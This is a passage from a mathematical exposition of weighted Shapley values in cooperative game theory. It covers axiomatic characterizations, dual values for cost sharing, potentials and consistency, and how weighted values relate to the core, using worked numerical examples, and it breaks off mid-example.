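Checking that weighted values satisfy all five conditions is routine except for partnership, which needs a short argument. Of the partners, only the last to arrive adds anything, and the amount depends only on which outsiders are already present. Whoever those outsiders are, each partner's chance of being last is proportional to its weight, or zero if another partner belongs to a higher class. The partners' payoffs are therefore in the same proportions as in a unanimity game among themselves.

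In the other direction, Kalai and Samet start with an unknown rule that satisfies the axioms and recover its weight system from a few payoffs. They first look at the unanimity game that requires every player. Suppose the rule pays four players 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. Players 1 and 2 then form the highest class, with their payoffs as weights. Kalai and Samet next look at the unanimity game that requires only players 3 and 4. If the rule pays them 3/4 and 1/4, they form the second class, with those weights. With more players, the process continues until everyone has a class. Each step places at least one more player in a class, because efficiency and the dummy-player axiom make the payoffs of the players still in the game add up to one.

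The partnership axiom then determines the division in every other unanimity game. For instance, one unit might require only players 2, 3 and 4. These three are partners in the game that requires all four players, because no smaller group can produce anything there. Their joint payoff in that game is 1/3, all of which goes to player 2. By the partnership axiom, they must divide a prize of 1/3 among themselves in the same way, so player 2 also receives the whole unit when only these three are needed. This step can't determine how players 3 and 4 would divide a unit on their own, because their joint payoff in the four-player game is zero, so the proof treats them separately.

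The last step extends the result from prizes of one unit to arbitrary games. By additivity, doubling a prize doubles the payoffs, and the same reasoning covers any fraction. Positivity extends this to prizes such as √2, because the payoffs must lie between those for slightly smaller and slightly larger fractions. Since every game is a sum of unanimity games with its dividends as the prizes, the rule must be the weighted value for the recovered weight system.

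Kalai and Samet point out that this proof could replace efficiency with a weaker assumption, that the rule pays something to someone in every unanimity game, because partnership then implies efficiency. Consider a rule that pays two equal partners 0.45 each from a prize of 1 and leaves the rest undistributed. Their joint payoff is 0.9, and dividing 0.9 by the same rule would give them only 0.405 each, which violates the partnership axiom.

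To obtain only positive weights, with everyone in one class, Kalai and Samet strengthen positivity. They require every payoff to be greater than zero whenever no player is null and no coalition's worth falls when a player joins. When one unit of worth requires all the players, none of them is null, so the first step of the proof now places them all in the highest class. The original version of positivity allows an indispensable player to receive nothing, which many partners would consider unfair. The stronger version rules this out, but it also excludes the limiting cases.

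### Sharing costs

Shapley returned to weights in 1981, in a comment on allocating joint costs. In cost sharing, the ordinary weighted value can have the opposite of the intended effect.

Suppose three hauliers, X, Y and Z, need a private road. The first stretch costs 60, and all three use it. The second costs 30, and only Y and Z use it. X alone would spend 60, and any group that includes Y or Z would spend 90. The hauliers want heavier users to pay more, so they choose weights of 1, 2 and 3 to match the tonnage they carry.

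| Division of the cost | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Weighted Shapley value, weights 1:2:3 | 35 | 34 | 21 |
| Shapley's cost rule, weights 1:2:3 | 10 | 32 | 48 |

Under the weighted Shapley value, Z pays the least even though it carries the most. The first haulier to arrive that needs a stretch of road pays for it, and Z's large weight makes it likely to arrive late, when others have already paid. In effect, a larger weight gives a haulier a larger share of the savings. Cooperation saves the hauliers 150 of the 240 that separate roads would cost, and Z receives 69 of that saving. This could be appropriate if the weights represented bargaining ability, but it is wrong for weights that represent use.

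Shapley's cost rule splits each cost among the players who need it, in proportion to their weights. The hauliers split the 60 as 10, 20 and 30, and Y and Z split the 30 as 12 and 18. Shapley only stated the axioms for this rule, and Dehez (2011) supplied the proof in *Allocation of fixed costs*. Dehez also showed that this is the only rule that allocates additional fixed costs fairly, meaning that only the players concerned contribute, in proportion to their weights.

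The cost rule is the ordinary weighted value applied to a different game, called the dual game. In the dual game, the worth of a coalition S is

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S),

where N is the set of all players. For costs, v*(S) is the amount the others would save if S withdrew. If any single haulier withdrew, the remaining two would still need the whole road, so they would save nothing. If Y and Z both withdrew, X would save the 30 for the second stretch. The only nonzero dividends of the dual game are therefore 30 for Y and Z and 60 for all three. Neither is negative, and splitting them by weight gives the last row of the table.

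The dual value is also an average over arrival orders, with each order drawn from first to last. Each haulier's chance of arriving first is proportional to its weight, so Z has a 3/6 chance of paying for the first stretch.

Kalai and Samet characterize the dual values by changing only the partnership axiom. They replace partners with what they call a coalition of representatives, in which any one member has the same effect as all of them together. Y and Z are representatives because either one makes the second stretch necessary and the other adds no further cost. Together they pay 80, and the revised axiom requires them to divide it as they would divide a cost of 80 that either could cause alone, which gives 32 and 48.

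### The overlap between the two families

With two players, the weighted and dual weighted families contain the same rules. A dual value with weights 1 and 3 gives the same payoffs as a weighted value with weights 3 and 1. Kalai and Samet prove that with three or more players and positive weights, only the ordinary Shapley value belongs to both families.

A profit of one unit that requires A, B and C shows why. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, the weighted value gives C 3/5. A dual value can match every two-player division only if it uses the inverse weights, 1, 1 and 1/3, because inverting the weights swaps the roles of two players. But the dual value with those weights gives C 9/14, so no dual value matches this weighted value for all three players.

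Kalai and Samet use this result to derive the Shapley value without assuming symmetry. A rule for three or more players that satisfies the strengthened positivity axiom, the partnership axiom and its dual, and the other three axioms must treat interchangeable players equally. The two families can overlap further when there are priority classes. For example, a rule that always uses one fixed arrival order belongs to both families, with the ranking of the classes reversed between them.

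When partners choose unequal weights, their shares depend on whether they calculate with the game or its dual, so an agreement that specifies only the weights does not determine the division. Equal weights give the same shares either way.

### Group size as a weight

Anyone who accepts Kalai and Samet's axioms must use some weighted value, but the authors note that the axioms do not specify the weights. Kalai and Samet leave that choice to considerations such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. The only weights they derive mathematically come from the sizes of the groups that the players represent, such as parties, cities or management boards.

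Suppose three siblings own one plot of land and a neighbour owns the next. A developer will pay one unit for both plots and nothing for either alone. If the family counts as one player, the Shapley value gives the family and the neighbour half each. Kalai and Samet instead apply the ordinary Shapley value to the individuals and add up the payoffs within each group. The result depends on how the family makes decisions.

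If all three siblings must agree to sell, the sale requires all three and the neighbour, so each of the four receives 1/4. The family therefore receives 3/4 and the neighbour 1/4. This is the weighted value with the group sizes, 3 and 1, as weights.

If any one sibling can sell the family's plot, the sale requires the neighbour and at least one sibling. The neighbour completes the sale unless the neighbour arrives first, which happens a quarter of the time, so the neighbour receives 3/4. The siblings receive 1/12 each, or 1/4 together. This is the dual value with the same weights of 3 and 1. Each sibling is in a weaker position than the neighbour because another sibling can replace them, while nobody can replace the neighbour.

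The effect reverses for costs. Suppose an access road creates a cost of one unit if even one person from either household uses it. All four people are then interchangeable, so each pays 1/4 and the family of three pays 3/4. This is again the dual value with weights of 3 and 1.

Both results hold for any game between groups, not just for a single sale. When every member must agree, a group's chance of joining last is proportional to its size, as in the earlier example of managers who had to sign before a firm could join. When any member can act, a group joins as soon as its first member arrives, so larger groups tend to join early.

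In the managers example, all three of C's managers had to sign, and C received 22.6. If any one of them can commit the firm, C joins much earlier on average and its payoff falls to 13.6, while A receives 57.7 and B 18.7. With only one manager, C would receive 18. Having three managers instead of one can therefore raise or lower C's payoff, depending on whether all of them must sign or any one can.

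The argument relies on a more general result by Kalai and Samet. If partners merge into one player whose weight is the sum of their weights, the merged player receives exactly what the partners received together, and nobody else's payoff changes. Under equal weights, merging reduces the three siblings' joint share from 3/4 to 1/2, but giving the merged player a weight of 3 restores it. The result does not cover the earlier game in which any two of three players can secure the whole profit. No two players are partners in that game, so a merged pair still takes everything, whatever its weight.

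Kalai and Samet present their two decision rules as special cases, and a majority rule fits neither. If any two of the three siblings can sell the plot, the neighbour completes the sale by arriving third or fourth, which happens half the time. The family therefore receives 1/2, as a single owner would. A weight of 1 gives this result for the plot but not for the venture, where C receives 17.8 if two of its three managers must sign, compared with 18 under equal weights. No fixed weight reproduces majority decisions in every game. Headcount is even harder to justify as a weight for a company whose directors decide whether it joins a venture, since most of its employees can neither make nor block that decision.

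## Fairness conditions that replace equal treatment, 1989 to 2026

Weighted Shapley values don't always pay players who contribute equally in proportion to their weights, so proportional payment can't replace symmetry as a fairness condition for them. Suppose player 3 can earn one unit of profit with player 1 and another with player 2, and players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3. Players 1 and 2 are symmetric because each earns nothing without player 3 and one unit with player 3. Player 1 receives 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4 and player 2 receives 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5. Player 2 has twice the weight of player 1 but receives only 1.6 times as much.

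The two players never share a dividend with each other. Each divides a unit with player 3, so the ratio of their payoffs also depends on player 3's weight, and is close to 1 if that weight is very small and close to 2 if it is very large. In the glove market, the player with the lower weight can even receive more. If the two right-glove owners have weights of 1 and 3, they receive 30 and 15 cents respectively. Haeringer's rule agrees with Shapley's weights when no dividend is negative, so his condition that interchangeable players receive payoffs proportional to their weights can hold only for a narrower group of players.

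That group consists of mutually dependent players. Two players are mutually dependent if neither adds anything to a coalition that lacks the other, which makes them a partnership of two in Kalai and Samet's sense. The inventors P and Q, for example, had weights of 2 and 1 and received 14 and 7. Mutually dependent players always receive payoffs in exact proportion to their weights, because any coalition with a nonzero dividend includes both players or neither, and they split each dividend they share by weight. *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values* (Casajus, 2018) describes symmetric players as equally productive and mutually dependent players as only jointly productive.

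### Proportional payoffs and matching signs

Nowak and Radzik (1995), in *On axiomatizations of the weighted Shapley values*, take the weights as given and adopt the axiom that mutually dependent players receive payoffs in proportion to them. Together with efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition, this axiom uniquely determines the weighted Shapley value for those weights. The proof is the same as for the ordinary Shapley value, except that the members of a coalition in a unanimity game, who are mutually dependent, split the prize by weight instead of equally.

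A second characterization by Nowak and Radzik uses Young's strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's payoff not fall if none of its contributions falls. Weighted values meet this requirement because the chance of each arrival order depends on the weights and not on the coalitions' worths. Becoming more productive therefore can't lower a player's payoff, even in Owen's game, where gaining weight can.

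Both results take the weights as given. Casajus assumes much less in *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values*. His condition, weak sign symmetry, requires only that the payoffs of two mutually dependent players are both positive, both negative or both zero, without specifying weights or amounts. The values that satisfy it and the same three conditions are exactly the weighted Shapley values with positive weights.

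Requiring mutually dependent players to receive payoffs of the same sign can lead to fixed ratios. For example, a rule might divide a prize that requires players 1, 2 and 3 into shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, but divide a prize that requires only players 1 and 2 equally. If a game combines a gain of 60 that requires all three players with a loss of 48 that arises whenever players 1 and 2 work together, players 1 and 2 are mutually dependent. Player 1 receives 30 − 24 = 6, and player 2 receives 20 − 24 = −4. If the rule had kept the ratio of 3:2 for the pair, they would have borne 28.8 and 19.2 of the loss and received 1.2 and 0.8. Béal and Navarro (2020), in *Necessary versus equal players in axiomatic studies*, prove that a rule whose ratios vary between coalitions always produces opposite signs in some game of this kind.

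The argument relies on games with losses. If no dividend is negative, the rule with varying ratios also pays every partner a positive share, and weak sign symmetry does not rule it out. Partners who expect to share only gains might reasonably find the case for fixed ratios weaker than the theorem suggests.

Applying the sign condition to all symmetric players rules out unequal weights. Suppose two firms would each earn 10 alone, but a contract obliges them to work together and they earn only 4. Their joint dividend is −16. With weights of 1 and 3, they bear 4 and 12 of it, so one firm receives 6 and the other has to pay 2. The firms are symmetric, but they are not mutually dependent because each can earn something alone. Weak sign symmetry therefore allows this result, while the stronger condition, sign symmetry, rules it out. Casajus (2018) showed in *Sign symmetry vs symmetry* that sign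 symmetry can replace symmetry in Young's characterization of the Shapley value, and his later paper showed the same for the version with additivity.

The table shows which rules remain when each requirement joins efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition.

| Required payoffs | For mutually dependent players | For all symmetric players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The Shapley value | The Shapley value |
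| Of the same sign | All weighted values with positive weights | The Shapley value |
| In proportion to given, unequal weights | The weighted value for those weights | No rule |

A two-player game is enough to prove the last entry. Each player earns 1 alone, and the two earn 2 together. In this game, the other three conditions give each player 1, whatever the weights.

Béal and Navarro narrow the comparison further, to necessary players, without whom no coalition earns anything. The inventors are not necessary, since the manufacturer earns 20 without them. Requiring equal pay for necessary players still leads to the Shapley value, and requiring only that their payoffs have the same sign still leads to the positively weighted values. Someone who accepts the other three conditions, and accepts equal pay for two partners who are both indispensable to every profit, is therefore committed to the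 Shapley value, even if they reject equal pay for symmetric players in general.

*Sign properties and axiomatizations of the weighted division values* (Li, Xu and van den Brink, 2021) replaces the null-player condition with the requirement that a player receive nothing if every coalition it joins is worth zero. With this change, sign symmetry permits unequal weights, but the resulting rules divide the total profit by weight, regardless of what smaller coalitions can earn. In the three-firm venture, weights of 1:1:3 would give A only 18 of the 90, although A earns 40 alone.

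In his paper on mutual dependence, Casajus also characterizes the positively weighted values without additivity, using efficiency and two other conditions. One is that removing a null player leaves all other payoffs unchanged. The other, superweak differential marginality, requires two players' payoffs to move in the same direction when only their joint productivity changes.

### What partners lose when one of them leaves

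All of these conditions compare players who are alike in some respect. Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, had already found a method that applies to any two players. They assign each game a number, its potential, and pay each player the amount by which the potential falls when that player leaves. Only one way of assigning potentials makes these payments add up to the worth of the full group of players in every game, and the resulting payments are the Shapley value.

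Under a weighted value, each player receives its weight multiplied by the fall in the weighted potential when that player leaves. The weighted potential of a coalition S is the sum of d(T)/w(T) over all coalitions T within S, including S itself. With weights of 1:1:3, the venture has these potentials.

| Firms present | Weighted potential |
|---|---|
| A, B | 56.00 |
| A, C | 46.33 |
| B, C | 13.33 |
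| A, B, C | 63.53 |

If C leaves, the potential falls by 7.53, which multiplied by C's weight of 3 gives C's payoff of 22.6. The potential falls by 50.2 if A leaves and by 17.2 if B leaves, and these amounts equal their payoffs.

The potential also implies that two players' losses from each other's departure are in the ratio of their weights. If C left, A would receive 46 in a venture with B, 4.2 less than before. If A left, C would receive only its stand-alone 10, 12.6 less than before. These losses are in the ratio 1:3, like the weights, although A and C contribute very different amounts. Each loss is the firm's share of the dividends that require both A and C, so the losses match the weights for every pair of players in every game. With equal weights the two losses are equal, a property called balanced contributions, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1980.

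*Players Indifferent to Cooperate and Characterizations of the Shapley Value* (Manuel, González-Arangüena and van den Brink, 2012) considers two players who refuse to work together, rather than one who leaves. If A and C refuse, the venture loses the 12 they produce as a pair and the 6 that requires all three firms. Under weights of 1:1:3, A again loses 4.2 and C 12.6, while B loses 1.2 even though it still works with both. With equal weights, the two players who refuse lose the same amount. Manuel and colleagues combine this condition with efficiency and a requirement that, if two players have nothing to gain from each other, directly or through others, one's departure must not change the other's payoff. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, and Manuel and colleagues extend the result to weighted values.

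For partners choosing a rule, this may be the clearest statement of what a weight does. If C has three times A's weight, C gains three times as much as A from their working together and loses three times as much if they stop. This is easy to defend if the weights measure effort or investment, since the partner who puts in more has more at stake. But a partner with a large weight also depends more on the others staying.

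### Reopening a settlement

Hart and Mas-Colell also introduced a condition called consistency. Suppose the three firms agree on payoffs of 50.2 for A, 17.2 for B and 22.6 for C. B takes its share, and A and C reconsider how to divide the remaining 72.8. Each compares its share with what it could keep by working with B alone and paying B the amount the rule prescribes for that pair. A and B would earn 62 together, of which B would receive 16 and A would keep 46. B and C would earn 20 together, of which B would receive 10 and C would keep 10.

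A and C therefore have a surplus of 72.8 − 46 − 10 = 16.8 to divide. Splitting it 1:3 gives A another 4.2 and C another 12.6, so they end up with 50.2 and 22.6 again. A consistent rule always reproduces its own payoffs in this way, whichever players have settled first. Yokote (2013), in *Strong Addition Invariance and axiomatization of the weighted Shapley value*, gives the general formula. If the players outside S have settled, the new worth of a coalition T within S is

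v(T and the outsiders) − the outsiders' payoffs in the game among T and the outsiders.

*Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) restates the result that the Shapley value is the only consistent rule that splits the surplus of every two-player game equally. The proof doesn't separately assume additivity, efficiency or the null-player condition. If two players instead split their surplus in proportion to fixed weights, consistency leads to the weighted Shapley value.

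This is an attractive basis for weights, because partners need to agree only on how any two of them would divide a surplus. However, the pairwise ratios must be consistent. If A and B split 1:1 and A and C split 1:3, then B and C must also split 1:3. Otherwise no division of a prize that requires all three firms could match all three ratios. One weakness in the story of the settlement is that A's alternative assumes B is still available for 16, although B has already left with 17.2.

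Priority classes require a more complicated potential. Hart and Mas-Colell said that their result extended to these classes but gave no proof. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (2014) gave a proof using a potential with a separate component for each class.

Other conditions specify changes in the worths that should not change payoffs. Youngsub Chun proposed in 1989 that adding a prize that requires a particular coalition should not affect the payoff of anyone outside it. Yokote notes that Chun's characterization of the weighted values two years later again included the partnership axiom among its conditions. Yokote's own condition concerns what players can earn without one another. Suppose A and C form a venture without B, earning 40 and 10 alone and 62 together. With weights of 1:3, they receive 43 and 19. If A's stand-alone worth rises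 by 1 and C's by 3, while their joint profit remains 62, their payoffs stay the same. The general version gives every coalition with exactly one member of a chosen group an extra amount proportional to that member's weight, and requires all payoffs to remain unchanged. Yokote proves that only the weighted value satisfies this condition and also pays a player its stand-alone worth if it always adds exactly that amount.

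Partners might not expect that a larger weight, which gives a partner more of the surplus from cooperation, also reduces what that partner gains when its stand-alone worth rises. In the example, if only C's stand-alone worth rises by 1, the surplus shrinks by 1. C would have received three quarters of that amount, so its payoff rises by only 1/4. The same improvement for A raises A's payoff by 3/4.

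### Consistent sharing of dividends

Instead of using weights, partners could also divide dividends by choosing separate shares for every coalition. For three players this takes five numbers, one for each pair and two for the full coalition. Weights take only two, because only their ratios matter. For ten players, separate shares take 4,097 numbers, compared with nine for weights.

Dehez describes a series of restrictions that reduce this freedom. A mild one requires that a player's share of a dividend not rise when the coalition grows. This allows many rules that are not weighted values, including some that give players a reason to leave. In Dehez's example, four players form a convex game in which a coalition of s members earns s − 1. One set of shares that satisfies the restriction pays them 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1. The first three players receive 1.9 together, but they could earn 2 by leaving.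 No weighted value would give them a reason to leave, because weighted values are averages over arrival orders, and every such average lies in the core of a convex game. A stronger restriction, due to Valery Vasil'ev, allows only averages over arrival orders, but the orders may have any probabilities.

In 2000, Jean Derks, Hans Haller and Hans Peters found the restriction that leads to weights. They treat the shares in the full coalition like probabilities of winning a prize. If some players are absent, the others' probabilities are updated by the usual rule for conditional probability. For example, shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become 3/5 and 2/5 when the third player is absent, because the first two had a combined chance of 5/6. Sharing rules with this property are weighted Shapley values, with the original shares as weights.

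Dehez sees a use for the freedom that conditional probability removes. When several people cause successive parts of a loss, a court could decide separately how to divide each part. Business partners may want the same freedom. If C's engineers are essential to its work with A but have little to do once B joins, the partners might want C's share to be smaller relative to A's in the larger group. Conditional probability doesn't allow this, but the mathematics doesn't show that the partners would be wrong to want it.

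### Recovering weights from preferences

Ertemel used the same updating rule to derive weights from a person's judgements. He starts from Alvin Roth's 1977 work, which treats the value of a game as the usefulness of holding a particular position in it. Roth assumed that a position in a project requiring r players is worth the same as a 1/r chance of having the whole return alone, which leads to the ordinary Shapley value. Ertemel instead asks the evaluator to supply the chance.

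Suppose a project returns one unit only if players 1, 2 and 3 all take part. The evaluator compares holding player 1's position with entering a lottery for the whole unit. If the evaluator is indifferent between the two when the chance of winning is 1/2, player 1's share is 1/2. The same comparison might give players 2 and 3 shares of 1/3 and 1/6.

These answers describe a division only under several assumptions. Having the whole unit alone must be worth the same in every position. No position that helps produce a gain may have a negative value, and a position that adds nothing must have a value of zero. The evaluator must be indifferent between a lottery over two games and a single game with the average of their worths, which provides additivity. The values of the positions in each project must also add up to one. This last assumption is strong. Someone who dislikes depending on partners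 might value each of three positions at a quarter of a unit, and no weighted value would then fit their answers.

Given these assumptions, the evaluator's judgements form a weighted Shapley value exactly when they satisfy Luce conditioning, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Luce conditioning extends the updating rule of Derks and his colleagues to allow shares of zero.

The evaluator's judgements about pairs are enough to find the weights. In the example, the odds are 3:2 between players 1 and 2 and 2:1 between players 2 and 3. The odds between players 1 and 3 must be the product, 3:1, so player 1 must receive 3/4 when only those two are needed. If the evaluator says 3/5 instead, no set of weights fits all three answers. This product rule applies when both members of each pair receive something. If one member's position is worthless, that player belongs to a lower priority class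 than the other, and the ranking must be transitive. For example, if players 1 and 2 share a class and players 2 and 3 share a class, player 3 can't have priority over player 1. Ertemel proves that answers about pairs fit a weighted value if and only if they pass both tests, and that the value is then unique.

That value predicts the evaluator's answers for all larger projects, and any of those predictions could be wrong. Four partners have six pairs and five larger coalitions to check, while ten partners have 45 pairs and 968 larger coalitions. For example, an evaluator might divide the prize equally in every pair but choose shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for a project that involves all three players. The equal splits imply equal weights, but the three-player shares contradict this because the ratios between the players' shares have changed. Shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 would also contradict equal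 weights, since the third position is worth nothing although neither of the other two outranks it.

Testing only some of the larger coalitions isn't enough. Ertemel describes an evaluator who divides equally in every coalition of up to three players but assigns 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 when all four are needed. Only the four-player division differs from the ordinary Shapley value. The extension to other games also depends on additivity and the null-player condition, which can't be tested with answers about unanimity games.

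Ertemel's results are theoretical and assume that the evaluator reports exact points of indifference. Real answers would contain errors, so the product rule would almost never hold exactly. A share of zero would also be hard to distinguish from a very small one, although the difference determines whether a player belongs to a lower class. Ertemel provides no statistical test and no procedure that would give evaluators a reason to answer honestly, which matters if the evaluator is also a partner.

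Even perfect answers would show only that the evaluator's weights are coherent. A partner who consistently gives its own position nine times the weight of every other passes all the tests. If another partner does the same for its own position, the partners still have to decide whose weights to use.

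## Weighted values and stability against breakaway groups, 1988 to 2022

Partners who disagree about weights may still agree that no group of them should have a reason to leave, which is the condition that defines the core. In 1992, Dov Monderer, Dov Samet and Lloyd Shapley proved that every core division of any game is the weighted value for some weight system. The converse, that every weight system gives a core division, holds only in convex games. In other games, partners can have good reasons for their weights and still arrive at a division that some of them would reject. These results do not address whether a single player would want to change its own actions.

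### The core of Owen's game

In Owen's game, players 1 and 2 can earn 12 together, and all three players can earn no more. A core division must therefore give players 1 and 2 the whole 12 and player 3 nothing. Players 1 and 3 can earn 6 together, and so can players 2 and 3. Since player 3 receives nothing, players 1 and 2 must each receive at least 6, so the only core division is 6, 6 and 0.

Equal weights pay 5, 5 and 2. Players 1 and 2 then receive 10 between them and can do better alone, where they could have 6 each. No other positive weights solve the problem. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, player 3 receives

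6w₃/(w₁ + w₃) + 6w₃/(w₂ + w₃) − 12w₃/(w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

The first two denominators are smaller than the third, so the two gains always exceed the loss and player 3 always receives something. If player 3's weight is 0.01 and the others each have a weight of 1, player 3 receives about 0.06, which players 1 and 2 could still gain by leaving.

Priority classes can produce the core payoffs of 6, 6 and 0. If player 3 ranks below the other two, these payoffs result whatever the weights of players 1 and 2. If player 3 ranks above them, it still receives nothing, but players 1 and 2 receive 6 each only if their weights are equal.

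### Why weights can reach any core division

The definition of a weighted value does not refer to what groups could earn by leaving. Monderer, Samet and Shapley, whom Dehez quotes, found their result "somewhat surprising in light of the difference in concept behind these solutions".

One way to prove it starts with a division x that gives every coalition short of the full group strictly more than its worth. For positive weights w, let

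G(w) = Σ d(S) log w(S) − Σ xᵢ log wᵢ,

where the first sum runs over all coalitions and the second over all players. If player i's weight rises by 1 per cent, the first sum rises by about 1 per cent of i's weighted value, and the second by about 1 per cent of xᵢ. At the lowest point of G, a small change in a weight makes no difference, so every player's weighted value must equal its payoff in x.

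The last step is to show that G has a lowest point. Doubling all the weights leaves G unchanged, so only their ratios matter. Suppose the members of a coalition S already have small weights and these shrink by a further factor of k. The first sum falls by about v(S) log k, because the dividends of the coalitions inside S add up to v(S), and every other coalition includes an outsider whose much larger weight keeps its total weight almost unchanged. The second sum falls by log k times S's total payoff under x, which is larger than v(S), so G rises. Any extreme set of weights results from steps like this one, so G is high at all the extremes and must have its lowest point between them.

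In the three-firm venture, for example, x could be the equal split of the surplus, which pays A 50 and the other two firms 20 each. G is then lowest when A has a weight of about 0.57 and B and C each have a weight of 1. With these weights, A receives its own 40, about 8.7 from its two pairs and 1.3 from the dividend of all three firms, for a total of 50.

The argument needs one more step if x gives some coalition exactly its worth, as the core division of Owen's game does. That step is to subtract a small amount from the worth of every coalition except the full group. The division x then gives each of these coalitions more than its reduced worth, so some positive weights produce x. In Owen's game, player 3's weight is about 0.09 when the reduction is 0.6 and about 0.01 when it is 0.06. As the reduction approaches zero, so does the weight, which puts player 3 in a lower priority class than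 the others. In general, the theorem needs priority classes to describe the limits of such sequences of weights.

Yokote (2017) extended the theorem to games in which players cannot freely transfer profit among themselves. Every allocation in the core of such a game comes from one of the weighted rules that Kalai and Samet had proposed for these games, again counting limiting cases.

### Convex games

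The three-firm venture is convex, so its partners can choose any weights without giving a group a reason to leave. For example, they could give C eight times the weight of A or B.

| Coalition | Worth | Total payoff with weights 1:1:8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 47.93 |
| B | 10 | 16.60 |
| C | 10 | 25.47 |
| A, B | 62 | 64.53 |
| A, C | 62 | 73.40 |
| B, C | 20 | 42.07 |
| A, B, C | 90 | 90.00 |

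A and B would lose the least by breaking away, 2.53 between them. Even a very large weight for C would only lower their joint payoff towards 62, the amount they could earn as a pair.

All weighted values of a convex game are in its core, because they are averages over arrival orders. Every core division is also a weighted value, so the core and the set of weighted values are the same.

Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved that this happens only in convex games. Take any two coalitions S and T, and let the players arrive in this order: the members of both coalitions, the rest of S, the rest of T, and then everyone else. A weight system can impose the order by giving each player a separate class. The members of S receive v(S) in total, the players who belong to both coalitions receive v(S ∩ T), and everyone in S or T together receives v(S ∪ T). That leaves the members of T with v(S ∪ T) − v(S)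 + v(S ∩ T). If the division is in the core, they must receive at least v(T), so

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

A game is convex if it satisfies this inequality for every pair of coalitions. Dehez (2024), in *Axiomatization of the core of positive games*, credits Tatsuro Ichiishi with proving in 1981 that a game is convex if every arrival order gives a core division.

In Owen's game, the inequality fails when S contains players 1 and 2 and T contains players 1 and 3, because the left side is 12 + 0 and the right side is 12 + 6. Under the order 1, 2, 3, the players receive 0, 12 and 0 respectively, although players 1 and 3 could earn 6 together.

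Convexity is also the exact condition under which extra weight never lowers a player's pay. Owen's arrival times help to explain why. Each player draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and arrives at time u^(1/w), where w is its weight. A player who draws 0.25 arrives at time 0.25 with a weight of 1, but at time 0.5 with a weight of 2. Raising one player's weight delays that player and leaves the others' arrival times unchanged. Everyone who would have arrived before the delayed player still does, and others may too, so in a convex game its contribution cannot fall. No other player can gain, because the delayed player is less likely to have arrived before them.

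If a game is not convex, there are two players, i and j, and a group S such that i adds less to S after j has joined than before. If the members of S are in the lowest class, i and j in the next, and everyone else above them, then i joins S either just before j or just after. Giving i a larger weight makes i more likely to join after j, when i adds less.

In Owen's game, S can be player 1 alone, with player 3 as i and player 2 as j. Player 3 adds 6 if it joins player 1 before player 2 does, and nothing if it joins after player 2. It receives 3 when players 2 and 3 have equal weights, but 1.5 when its weight is three times player 2's. Positive weights that approximate these classes have almost the same effect. If player 1 has a weight of 0.01 and player 2 a weight of 1, raising player 3's weight from 1 to 3 cuts its payoff from 2.97 to 1.50.

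### Random orders and free shares

Four years before the results on weighted values, Robert Weber showed in *Probabilistic values for games* (1988) that the core lies inside a larger set. He studied rules under which each player has its own probabilities for the groups it might join and receives its average contribution to them. The payments need not add up to the whole profit. For example, if a unit of profit requires all three players, and each considers the four possible groups of the others equally likely, each receives only 1/4. Weber proved that a rule's payments add up in every game only if they could all come from one set of probabilities for the orders in which players arrive.

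The Weber set consists of every division that can result from assigning probabilities to the orders in which players arrive. It includes the weighted values, but weights allow far fewer of these assignments. Ten players can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so giving each order its own probability takes 3,628,799 numbers, while weights take only nine. The 1992 theorem is therefore much stronger than Weber's result about the core, because those nine numbers, with priority classes for the limiting cases, are enough to reach every core division.

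In Owen's game, the extra freedom allows a division that no weight system can produce. Suppose the players toss a coin to choose between the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. Player 3 arrives second either way and receives 6, while the other two receive 3 each on average. Any weight system that allows both orders must put all three players in one class, so player 3 would sometimes arrive first or last and add nothing.

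The Harsanyi set is larger still. It contains every division that results from splitting each coalition's dividend among its members in non-negative shares. Vasil'ev introduced it in the 1970s, as did Hammer, Peled and Sorensen, who called it the selectope. *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000) builds the set from "selectors", which assign each dividend to a single member of its coalition. A three-player game has 24 selectors but only six arrival orders. Each order corresponds to the selector that gives every dividend to the last member of its coalition to arrive, so the Weber set lies within the Harsanyi set.

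| Set of divisions | What can vary | Player 3's possible pay in Owen's game |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Any division that no group can improve on | 0 |
| Weighted values | Weights and priority classes | 0 to 6 |
| Weber set | Probabilities of the arrival orders | 0 to 6 |
| Harsanyi set | Shares in each dividend | −12 to 12 |

Haeringer's rule gives player 1 a payoff of −1.05 in Owen's game. The resulting division is in the Harsanyi set but not in the Weber set. No player in this game reduces a group's worth by joining it, so no division in the Weber set gives a player a negative payoff.

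In a convex game the first three sets are identical. The Harsanyi set matches them only if no coalition of two or more players has a negative dividend. Dehez gives a convex game with a negative dividend. Each player earns nothing alone, players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, players 1 and 3 also earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 3, so the dividend of the full coalition is −1. Suppose player 1 receives the dividends of both its pairs, and player 2 receives the dividend of the other pair and the −1. Players 1, 2 and 3 then get 2, 1 and 0. Players 2 and 3 receive 1 between them but could earn 2 by leaving together.

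Convexity therefore does not guarantee stability when partners choose a separate share for every coalition. Dehez and Pacini calculated that only one in five convex three-player games has no negative dividends. The venture has none, so its partners could choose any shares without giving any group a reason to break away.

### Reasons for weights and reasons to stay

Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved that in any game, every stable division results from some set of weights. But the weights that the partners have reasons to use can still produce an unstable division, even in a game with many stable ones.

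In a three-player game from Dehez and Pacini, the players earn 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 40, 69 and 66. If all three earn 100 together, the core contains a wide range of payoffs, and equal weights give the stable payoffs 32, 25.5 and 42.5. But suppose player 3 works half as many hours as each of the others, and the players choose weights of 2:2:1 to match.

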